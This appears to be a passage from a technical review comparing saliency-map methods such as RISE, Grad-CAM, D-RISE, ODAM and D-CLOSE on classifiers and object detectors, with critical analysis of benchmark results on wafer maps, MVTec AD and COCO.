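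A map that always peaks at the centre would be a harder baseline. It scored 69.6% on VOC in tests by Fong and colleagues, where it had to hit one particular category, and a region that merges all categories is easier to hit. RELAX scored 68.7% and 67.8% on the two networks trained without labels. The two tests may differ in details such as the margin around each target, so this doesn't show that RELAX is worse than pointing at the centre. But it does make the pointing game results alone weak evidence that RELAX finds objects.

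The RELAX paper measures faithfulness by monotonicity and reports scores of 18.3 to 21.3 for RELAX and 12.8 to 15.4 for the gradient maps. However, the test used AlexNet as the classifier, not one of the three networks whose representations the maps explain. The score therefore measures whether pixels that matter to one network also matter to another. A map could describe ResNet50's representation well and still score badly because AlexNet relies on different parts of the image.

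In the user study, the two versions of RELAX received most of the 130 votes, and a random map included as a control received one. For certain photographs, some participants disagreed with most of the maps and would have drawn a different one, so a vote for RELAX may only mean that the participant found the other maps worse.

The 2024 REPEAT paper added a vision transformer, but its outside baselines were again gradient methods. One test compares a trained network's uncertainty map with that of a network with random weights. A positive score means that the trained network's map is more concentrated, as it should be. On VOC with ResNet50, Wickstrøm and colleagues report 0.48 for REPEAT, −0.08 for RELAX and −0.16 to −0.23 for the gradient methods. These scores support REPEAT's uncertainty maps, but the test doesn't check whether the importance maps are right.

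Karjauv and Albayrak found RELAX maps less focused than those from LaFAM, their activation-based method, so RELAX's advantage over gradient maps doesn't extend to all maps that work without a class. But a more focused map isn't necessarily a more accurate description of what the representation depends on.

### A test on wafer maps

The broad LATEC benchmark leaves out RISE, but *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) compares it with Grad-CAM on two manufacturing datasets. RISE did far better on one. On the other, it did worse on deletion for all three networks explained with Grad-CAM, but better on insertion for two of them.

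The first dataset consists of wafer maps. A wafer is a disc of silicon that holds many chips, and each pixel of its map shows whether the chip at that position works. Different patterns, such as a ring, a scratch or a central cluster, indicate different production faults. The networks had to sort 64 by 64 pixel maps into nine classes, one of them for wafers without a pattern.

Jia and colleagues trained four networks from scratch: ResNet18 with added attention modules, DenseNet121, and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. They used Grad-CAM for the first three, because these keep a spatial grid, and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the class token. The team also ran RISE on all four networks with 4,000 masks, an 8 by 8 grid and a keep probability of 0.5.

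Both tests used zero as the fill. In that case a random order of pixels has the same expected score on deletion and insertion, so the difference between the two scores shows how much better than chance a map's ranking is. These are the results for 198 wafer maps:

| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.531 | 0.045 |
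| ResNet18 | RISE | 0.091 | 0.858 | 0.767 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.501 | −0.043 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.130 | 0.823 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.048 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.096 | 0.823 | 0.727 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 | 0.468 |
| ViT-Tiny | RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 | 0.725 |

Jia and colleagues found that RISE works well on all four networks, while Grad-CAM is close to chance on all three where they used it. They confirmed the Grad-CAM result by deleting pixels in random order, which gave 0.498 for ResNet18 and 0.508 for DenseNet121. The Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18 showed almost the same blob in the upper left corner whatever the pattern on the wafer.

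Those Grad-CAM maps were also very stable, with average scores between 0.83 and 0.89 on a test that compares an image's map with the maps of slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies. A score of 1 means no change. A method that marks the same corner of every image also scores well on this test, so smooth and repeatable maps can still contain almost no information about the image.

Jia and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure largely to its indirect link with the network's decision, since it reconstructs importance from gradients instead of reading it from the computation. Low resolution is a simpler explanation. For images of 64 by 64 pixels, Swin-Tiny's last grid is only 2 by 2, and so are those of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 if they halve the image five times as usual. Enlarging four values to the full image can produce little more than a blob in one corner or along one side. By comparison,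 RISE had 64 mask cells and Attention Rollout had 256 patches.

One of their control experiments seems to contradict this explanation. Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, which has a much finer grid, scored 0.492 on deletion and was again no better than chance. But they took the map from the last layer, where the patch vectors of such a network have zero gradient, and the map in their example is blank. A better test of the resolution explanation would be to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier, finer layer of the convolutional networks.

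The results by class also fit the resolution explanation. Attention Rollout had the lowest deletion score in eight of the nine classes. DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM had the lowest score, 0.151, in the ninth, where the defect covers nearly the whole wafer and a map doesn't need fine detail to cover it. There are no results by class for RISE, so its scores for thin scratches and compact clusters are unknown.

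The fill has a large effect on the ranking. Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test for Grad-CAM and Attention Rollout with blurred pixels instead of zeros:

| Network and method | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

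The two transformers have the best scores with zero fill and the worst with blur. They probably score poorly with blur because blurring a small cluster of defects leaves enough of it visible for the network to recognise, so a map that correctly marks the cluster gets little credit. (Swin-Tiny's zero-fill score is 0.440 here because it comes from a single trained network, while the 0.432 in the earlier table matches the average over three.)

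They didn't repeat the test with blur for RISE, so we don't know how much of its lead would remain. Zero is a sensible fill for wafer maps because the background outside the disc is zero. But RISE's masks also use zero, which may favour RISE.

### Defects in product photographs

The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains 5,354 photographs of objects and materials such as carpets, metal nuts and transistors, with an outline of every defect. Jia and colleagues shrank the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and trained networks to tell defective items from good ones. They used the same four architectures, but started from ImageNet weights and trained each network only once. RISE used the same settings as before, so each mask cell was 32 pixels wide.

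The scores reportedly come from 200 defective test photographs. That number is probably rounded, since a stratified test set of 803 should contain only about 189. The last column gives the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked region and the defect.

| Network | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.846 | 0.433 | 0.133 |
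| ResNet18 | RISE | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.019 | 0.165 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.944 | 0.273 | 0.141 |
| DenseNet121 | RISE | 0.938 | 0.937 | −0.001 | 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.909 | 0.400 | 0.102 |
| Swin-Tiny | RISE | 0.709 | 0.927 | 0.218 | 0.162 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.085 | 0.244 |
| ViT-Tiny | RISE | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.136 | 0.116 |

On the three networks with Grad-CAM results, Grad-CAM does better than RISE on deletion, the reverse of the result on wafer maps. For ResNet18 and DenseNet121, the difference between RISE's insertion and deletion scores suggests that its ranking was hardly better than a random order. Yet RISE has a higher IoU with the defects than Grad-CAM on all three networks and a higher insertion score on two of them, so the preferred method depends on the metric.

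Jia and colleagues suggest that networks with different pretraining respond differently to random masks. Alternatively, the blank patches themselves may look like damage. With RISE's ranking, DenseNet121's average probability of "defective" was about 0.94 in both tests, so it stayed high for almost any mixture of photograph and blank pixels. If the score is high for nearly every masked copy, it contains little information about where the real defect is, and the map is mostly noise.

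This can't be the whole explanation, since removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order did lower the probability. Perhaps one compact blank area looks less like a defect than many scattered ones. Running RISE with a different fill would help test this, but Jia and colleagues list the fill among the settings they didn't vary.

Small defects may well be part of the problem, but the IoU scores suggest that the average defect wasn't tiny. Jia and colleagues computed IoU with the threshold set at the median, so each map normally marks half the image. The IoU of such a map can't exceed twice the share of the image that the defect covers. An average of 0.244 therefore requires an average defect of at least 12% of the image, or about eight mask cells. A few very large defects could account for this while most are small, and the averages don't show whether RISE does worse on the small ones.

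### Finer masks on the same photographs

To test whether the mask cells were too large, Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test with finer grids, using only 50 photographs for each:

| Network | 8 × 8, 200 photographs | 16 × 16, 50 photographs | 32 × 32, 50 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.839 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.709 | 0.855 | 0.795 |
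| ViT-Tiny | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.914 |

Only ResNet18 improves on its first score, and only on the finest grid. Individual deletion scores on the wafer maps had a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the spread is similar here, an average over 50 photographs has a standard error of 0.035, so ResNet18's improvement of 0.047 could be due to chance. ViT-Tiny's deterioration is much too large to be due to chance, but it could also arise if the 50 photographs differ systematically from the 200.

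Jia and colleagues conclude that the coarse grid alone doesn't explain RISE's poor results. Their test doesn't fully support this, because they apparently used the same number of masks for each grid. They list only one number, 4,000, and say they didn't test the effect of changing it. A 32 by 32 grid has 16 times as many cells as an 8 by 8 grid, and Sakowicz already needed more than 10,000 masks for grids finer than 12 by 12.

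Finer masks may therefore have made the maps both more precise and noisier. To separate the two effects, one could run each grid several times on the same photographs and add masks until the maps agree. If deletion remained poor, neither sampling noise nor cell size would be the main cause. One could also use the outlines in MVTec AD to group the results by defect area.

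## Comparisons on object detectors

Object detectors are a harder test than classifiers of how well a saliency method handles small objects, because each detection, a box with a class label, needs its own map. If a detector finds a bus, four people and a handbag in a street scene, the map for the handbag should differ from the map for the person carrying it, even though the person is much larger and in almost the same place.

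### How D-RISE explains one detection

D-RISE, from Petsiuk's 2021 paper, combines the random masks of RISE with a new target score. A detector returns many candidate boxes, and these change from one masked copy of the image to the next, so D-RISE needs a rule for finding the candidate that best matches the detection being explained and for measuring how good the match is.

It represents each detection by a vector with three parts: the corners of the box $L$, an objectness score $O$ (the probability that the box contains an object of any kind) and the class probabilities $P$. The similarity between the target detection $d_t$ and a candidate $d_j$ is

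$$s(d_t, d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j.$$

The first factor is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two boxes. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the class probabilities. Because the factors are multiplied, a candidate with a low value for any one gets a low score. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, the last factor is omitted.

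Suppose the target is a cup in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, with a class probability of 1 for "cup". In one masked copy, the detector proposes a box of the same size, shifted 10 pixels to the right, with an objectness of 0.7 and probabilities of 0.6 for "cup", 0.3 for "bowl" and 0.1 for "vase". The overlap is 90/110 = 0.82, the class match is $0.6/\sqrt{0.46}$ = 0.88, and the similarity is 0.82 × 0.88 × 0.7 = 0.51.

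D-RISE computes this value for every candidate in the masked copy and uses the highest as the mask's weight. The saliency map is the weighted sum of all the masks. One set of detector runs is enough to explain every detection in an image, because only the similarities differ. D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector didn't produce. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the backpack's box still marked the straps.

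The best match may belong to a different object. If a mask hides one of two people standing close together, the other person's box may still overlap the target by a fifth, so the mask gets a weight of up to 0.2 instead of 0. This reduces contrast in crowded scenes.

Petsiuk mostly used 5,000 masks with a 16 by 16 grid and a keep probability of 0.5. On a 640-pixel image, each mask cell is nominally 40 pixels wide. Some maps in the paper use a 30 by 30 grid, with cells about 21 pixels wide. These maps contain more "speckles", which Petsiuk attributes to finer masks needing a larger sample. This agrees with the earlier noise calculations, since the finer grid has 900 cells instead of 256.

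Random masks can still reveal something small if the output depends on it strongly. Petsiuk trained a detector on images in which every box around a fire hydrant had a blue dot at its top left corner. When the dot appeared elsewhere in a test image, the detector mistook the background for a hydrant, and the D-RISE map correctly marked the dot. The paper shows only a few images and gives no success rate, but this is a rare test in which the experimenters knew what caused the detection.

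### Why small boxes are more sensitive

When a mask hides part of the surroundings, the detector may still find the object but place the box slightly differently. For a square box of width $w$ that moves by $\delta$ pixels both sideways and downwards,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{(w-\delta)^2}{2w^2-(w-\delta)^2}.$$

These are the values for a shift of 4 pixels:

| Width of the box | IoU, sideways only | IoU, sideways and downwards |
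|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 32 pixels | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 100 pixels | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 300 pixels | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Shifting a box by 4 pixels both horizontally and vertically reduces the similarity by 61% for the smallest box and 5% for the largest, even if the detector's confidence in the class stays the same. If hiding a patch of background causes such a shift, that patch gets much more saliency in the small object's map than in the large object's. The small object's map then spreads into the surroundings, and using more masks won't narrow it. The map correctly shows how the similarity responds, but it may mislead a viewer who wants to know why the detector detected a cup.

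The effect on noise is smaller. If every copy that shows the object loses the same share of its similarity, the contrast and the noise shrink together. Shifts that vary between copies add some noise. As a simple example, the ratio of contrast to noise falls by about a tenth if the box is 16 pixels wide, half the copies that show the object shift it by 4 pixels horizontally and vertically, and the similarity is zero when the object is hidden.

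### Activation-based maps for a single detection

Plain Grad-CAM can't separate two objects of the same class, because it gives each channel one weight for the whole image. Suppose a channel responds to people, and three neighbouring grid positions contain a person, an empty pavement and another person. The channel's values are (4, 0, 4). The left person's detection score depends only on the left position, so its gradients are (0.9, 0, 0). Grad-CAM averages them to 0.3 and multiplies the whole channel by this average to get (1.2, 0, 1.2), so both people look equally important for detecting the left one.

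Multiplying each value by the gradient at the same position gives (3.6, 0, 0) instead. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, build on this idea. For an output $Y$ of one detection, their map is

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\Big)\circ A^k\Big),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplication position by position and $\Phi$ smooths the gradients over an area that depends on the object's size. The output can be the class score or the position of one edge of the box, so ODAM can explain the two separately. In their examples, the class score depends mostly on the centre of the object, and the edges of the box depend on its extremities. D-RISE combines both in a single map.

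*G-CAME* takes a different approach:

1. Compute the gradient of the detection's class score with respect to the chosen layer. In many one-stage detectors, it's non-zero at only one grid position, the one that predicted the box.
2. Weight the feature maps by their average gradients, as in Grad-CAM.
3. Multiply each weighted feature map by a Gaussian mask, a round patch that is 1 at that grid position and fades towards 0 with distance. Then add up the results and apply ReLU.

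In Faster R-CNN, the gradient is non-zero at several positions, so G-CAME centres the patch on the highest one.

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, lists low noise and precise localisation among G-CAME's advantages. The Gaussian mask produces much of both by suppressing everything far from the detection, whether or not the detector used it. If a detector recognises skis partly by the poles, as in one of the D-RISE examples, G-CAME may remove the poles from the map. A high localisation score for G-CAME is therefore weak evidence that the map shows what the detector used.

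### Results from the methods' own developers

D-CLOSE takes its random segment masks from MFPP. In *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection*, Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use five scales, from 150 to 2,400 segments, with 800 masks per scale. They make one map per scale and merge them.

Each team in the following table tested its own method on COCO. The energy score is the result of the energy-based pointing game, and all scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

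| Tested by | Detector | Method | Pointing game | Energy score | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk | YOLOv3 | Grad-CAM | 0.523 | – | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| | | D-RISE | 0.966 | – | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| Zhao and Chan | FCOS | Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.207 | 0.928 | 0.368 |
| | | D-RISE | 0.826 | 0.174 | 0.734 | 0.434 |
| | | ODAM | 0.919 | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.503 |
| *G-CAME* | YOLOX-l | D-RISE | 0.86 | 0.184 | – | – |
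| | | G-CAME | 0.98 | 0.671 | – | – |
| Truong and colleagues | YOLOX | Grad-CAM | – | 0.269 | 0.057 | 0.702 |
| | | D-RISE | – | 0.112 | 0.043 | 0.812 |
| | | D-CLOSE | – | 0.355 | 0.027 | 0.909 |

In every comparison, the new method outperforms rivals run at or near their default settings. All three later teams ran D-RISE with a 16 by 16 grid, two with 5,000 masks and the G-CAME team with 4,000. None of these tests tuned the grid to the object, which Truong and colleagues say D-RISE needs for good results. The same five researchers at FPT Software wrote the G-CAME and D-CLOSE papers, so the two aren't independent. The deletion and insertion results aren't comparable between teams, because the scores and fills differ.

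D-RISE clearly beats plain Grad-CAM on deletion and insertion in all three studies that compare them. This is weak evidence about activation-based maps in general, because plain Grad-CAM marks every person in an image and so can't explain the detection of one person. ODAM is a fairer comparison, and it leads D-RISE by 7 points on insertion but by less than 1 point on deletion in a test that replaces pixels with random values.

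The gap is much larger in the energy score, at 73.1% for ODAM and 17.4% for D-RISE, partly because of the background level in D-RISE maps. Zhao and Chan also cut off each map at a series of thresholds and measured how well the remaining region overlapped with the object's outline. ODAM's best overlap was 0.421, at a threshold of 0.1, and D-RISE's was 0.249, at a threshold of 0.7. A map with a high background would do best at a high threshold, because at low thresholds it covers most of the image. The areas under the two curves are almost equal, at 0.163 and 0.157, but ODAM's best overlap is clearly higher, so the background level doesn't explain the whole gap.

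*G-CAME* reports one result that favours D-RISE. When the fifth of the pixels ranked most important by each method was replaced with the average colour, the detector's confidence fell by 42.3% for D-RISE and 36.8% for G-CAME, where a larger drop is better. D-RISE seems better at finding the pixels the detector relies on, and G-CAME at staying close to the object.

Zhao and Chan also tested the methods on CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes with an average of 22.6 people per image. D-RISE scored 1.5% in the pointing game, compared with 95.5% for ODAM. They attribute D-RISE's low score to the dataset having a single class, so the class probabilities don't help tell one detection from another.

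But 1.5% is implausibly low, since a method that marked a random person in each image would score about 4.4%. Zhao and Chan also asked people to look at a map and draw a box around the person the detector had found. Their answers were correct 60.7% of the time with D-RISE maps and 94.0% with ODAM maps. The D-RISE result is hard to reconcile with maps that almost never peak on the right person. The user study supports the claim that D-RISE has trouble in crowds, but not that it fails almost completely.

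Zhao and Chan also retrained the detector so that its maps for neighbouring objects would overlap less. ODAM's pointing game score on COCO rose from 91.9% to 93.3%, but its insertion score fell from 50.3% to 46.7%. They suggest a trade-off, because a map that separates objects well leaves out the context that the detector uses.

### Running times

D-RISE is slow on every detector:

| Tested by | Detector | D-RISE | Other method |
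|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk | YOLOv3 | 70 s per image | – |
| Petsiuk | Faster R-CNN | 170 s per image | – |
| Zhao and Chan | FCOS | about 3 minutes per image | ODAM, about 0.002 s per detection |
| *G-CAME* | YOLOX-l | 252 s | G-CAME, 0.435 s |
| Truong and colleagues | YOLOX | 98.7 s per object | D-CLOSE, 70 s per object |

The teams used different graphics cards, so their D-RISE times can't be compared with one another. Times per object can also exaggerate ODAM's speed advantage, because D-RISE can reuse its detector runs for all the objects in an image. If an image has ten detections, 70 seconds is 7 seconds each, which would still be thousands of times slower than ODAM.

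### Results by object size

*G-CAME* includes separate scores for tiny objects, whose boxes cover at most 0.5% of the image. In the 640 by 640 pixel input, the largest such box, if square, is about 45 pixels wide, slightly larger than a nominal mask cell. The COCO validation set contains more than 8,000 tiny objects. For these objects, the energy score was 0.9% for D-RISE and 26.1% for G-CAME.

D-RISE scores hardly better than a flat map, which would score 0.5% at most. Its background level probably accounts for part of the deficit. If the background makes up seven eighths of the map's total, as in the earlier estimate for RISE, and the average tiny object covers 0.2% of the image, subtracting the background would raise D-RISE's score to about 6%. This is close to the 5% calculated earlier for a small object under a coarse grid without noise, so most of the remaining gap could come from the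 size of the mask cells.

In the pointing game on tiny objects, D-RISE scored 12.7% and G-CAME scored 15.8%. For these objects, the test counted all pixels that shared the highest value instead of a single pixel, so the scores aren't comparable with the overall ones. But they suggest that G-CAME's large lead in energy doesn't extend to locating the object.

The paper also shows nearly identical D-RISE maps for two traffic lights that are close together. This would be expected if both lights usually fall into the same mask cell, because the masks then hide or show them together. According to the paper, a much finer grid might help but could leave the detector unable to predict anything. In Zhao and Chan's example, however, the 16 by 16 grid suited a baseball bat better than the much larger person, so the default grid isn't always too coarse for the smaller object.

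Truong and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They sorted COCO objects into three groups by the share of the image each box covers and used a clustering algorithm to set the limits.

| Object size | Method | Energy score | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Grad-CAM | 11.52% | 3.27% | 71.13% |
| Small | D-RISE | 0.06% | 2.27% | 83.27% |
| Small | D-CLOSE | 28.34% | 1.21% | 92.35% |
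| Medium | Grad-CAM | 59.11% | 13.92% | 68.78% |
| Medium | D-RISE | 26.89% | 12.28% | 73.06% |
| Medium | D-CLOSE | 69.50% | 6.53% | 85.74% |
| Large | Grad-CAM | 81.39% | 25.07% | 62.03% |
| Large | D-RISE | 55.57% | 17.43% | 64.05% |
| Large | D-CLOSE | 84.22% | 12.57% | 78.92% |

D-RISE's score of 0.06% on small objects is probably a misprint for 6%. D-CLOSE's overall energy score of 35.45% implies that 83% to 87% of the objects are in the small group. With those proportions, a score of 0.06% would give D-RISE an overall score of no more than about 7%, but Truong and colleagues report 11.17%. A score of 6% would fit. Grad-CAM's energy scores by object size are also inconsistent with its overall score, so the breakdown should be treated with some caution. The proportions also show that "small" covers most ordinary objects in COCO, not just tiny ones.

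D-RISE does worse than Grad-CAM on energy in every size group, including small objects, where it scores 6%, but it does better on deletion and insertion in every group. Its lead on insertion is largest for small objects, at 12 points, compared with 4 for medium and 2 for large ones. So the random masks rank the pixels around small objects better than Grad-CAM does, although they spread the total saliency over more of the image.

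D-CLOSE's lead over D-RISE on insertion is smallest for small objects (9 points) and largest for large ones (15 points). This suggests that the square cells don't mainly harm small objects, because if they did, the switch to segments should have helped small objects most.

Truong and colleagues also added the parts of D-CLOSE one at a time. The last column is insertion minus deletion:

| Version | Sparseness (maximum divided by mean) | Energy score | Insertion minus deletion |
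|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 4.43 | 11.17% | 76.93% |
| Segment masks | 3.42 | 12.25% | 87.31% |
| Segment masks, divided by the mask sum | 3.93 | 13.42% | 87.35% |
| Full D-CLOSE, with merging | 25.02 | 35.45% | 88.14% |

The segments account for nearly all the improvement in faithfulness but make the map slightly less sparse. Dividing by the mask sum changes little here, probably because the similarity in a detector can vary from near 0 to near 1.

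Merging the maps produces nearly all the gain in sparseness and energy, probably in large part by stretching the contrast. The merge starts with the first scale's map and, for each further scale, adds that scale's map and multiplies the sum by it. If all five maps had a value of 1 on the object and 0.5 on the background, the merged map would have 5 and 0.5. The ratio would rise from 2 to 10, though the five maps contain no more information than one. Truong and colleagues say that merging removes most of the noise, but we can't tell from their scores whether the gain comes from noise reduction or from this kind of rescaling.

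### Search-based methods and newer detectors

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, replace random sampling with a search. They divide the image into 100 segments and start with none of them selected. At each step, they try adding every remaining segment and keep the one that gives the highest sum of two scores:

- The clue score is the best match with the target (box overlap times class confidence) when only the selected segments are visible.
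- The collaboration score is 1 minus the best match when the selected segments are hidden and the rest are visible.

The map ranks segments by the order in which the search selects them. With 100 segments, the search tests 5,050 combinations, which is about the number of masks D-RISE uses. Each combination needs two images, one with the selected segments and one without them, so the search may take around 10,000 detector runs.

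Chen and colleagues tested their method against both D-RISE and ODAM. They had no stake in which of these two rivals did better, so this part of their results is the closest thing to a neutral comparison. All the figures are for COCO:

| Detector | Insertion, D-RISE | Insertion, ODAM | Deletion, D-RISE | Deletion, ODAM | Pointing game, D-RISE | Pointing game, ODAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 0.676 | 0.607 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 90.0% | 99.3% |
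| YOLOv3 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.189 | 0.277 | 88.2% | 98.4% |
| FCOS | 0.442 | 0.427 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 91.9% | 99.4% |
| SSD | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.062 | 0.091 | 92.4% | 97.8% |
| Grounding DINO | 0.441 | 0.310 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 95.0% | 54.3% |

D-RISE has the better insertion score on four of the five detectors and the better deletion score on three. ODAM wins the pointing game on the four conventional detectors. On FCOS, D-RISE is slightly ahead on insertion, whereas Zhao and Chan found ODAM well ahead on the same type of detector. One difference between the two evaluations is that Chen and colleagues' score includes box overlap, as does D-RISE's similarity measure, while Zhao and Chan measured only confidence.

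ODAM does much worse on Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a text description. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the detector mixing text and image information, so that the gradients reflect both. D-RISE doesn't use gradients and isn't affected.

Their own method scores best in every column of this comparison. On Grounding DINO, for example, it reaches 0.546 on insertion and 98.9% in the pointing game. The insertion and deletion results are much less impressive than they look, because the search optimises nearly the same quantities that these tests measure. The clue score is the height of the insertion curve at each step, and the collaboration score is 1 minus the height of the deletion curve.

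Chen and colleagues call D-RISE maps noisy and blame the random sampling. Their method has no such noise, but its energy score on Grounding DINO is only 20.5%, compared with 18.5% for D-RISE. Their method also isn't necessarily finer than D-RISE. On a 640 by 480 pixel image, an average segment covers about 3,070 pixels, while a cell of D-RISE's 16 by 16 grid covers 1,200. A small object whose colour resembles its surroundings could easily share a segment with them. More segments improved the scores, but the running time rose quickly.

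These scores are averages over objects of all sizes, so they don't show whether random masks are especially noisy on small ones. The clearest recent sign of sampling noise in detectors is still Andres and Del Ser's 2025 test, in which D-RISE did much worse in the pointing game with a tenth of the masks. Repeating that test separately for small and large objects would show whether using fewer masks lowers scores more on small ones.
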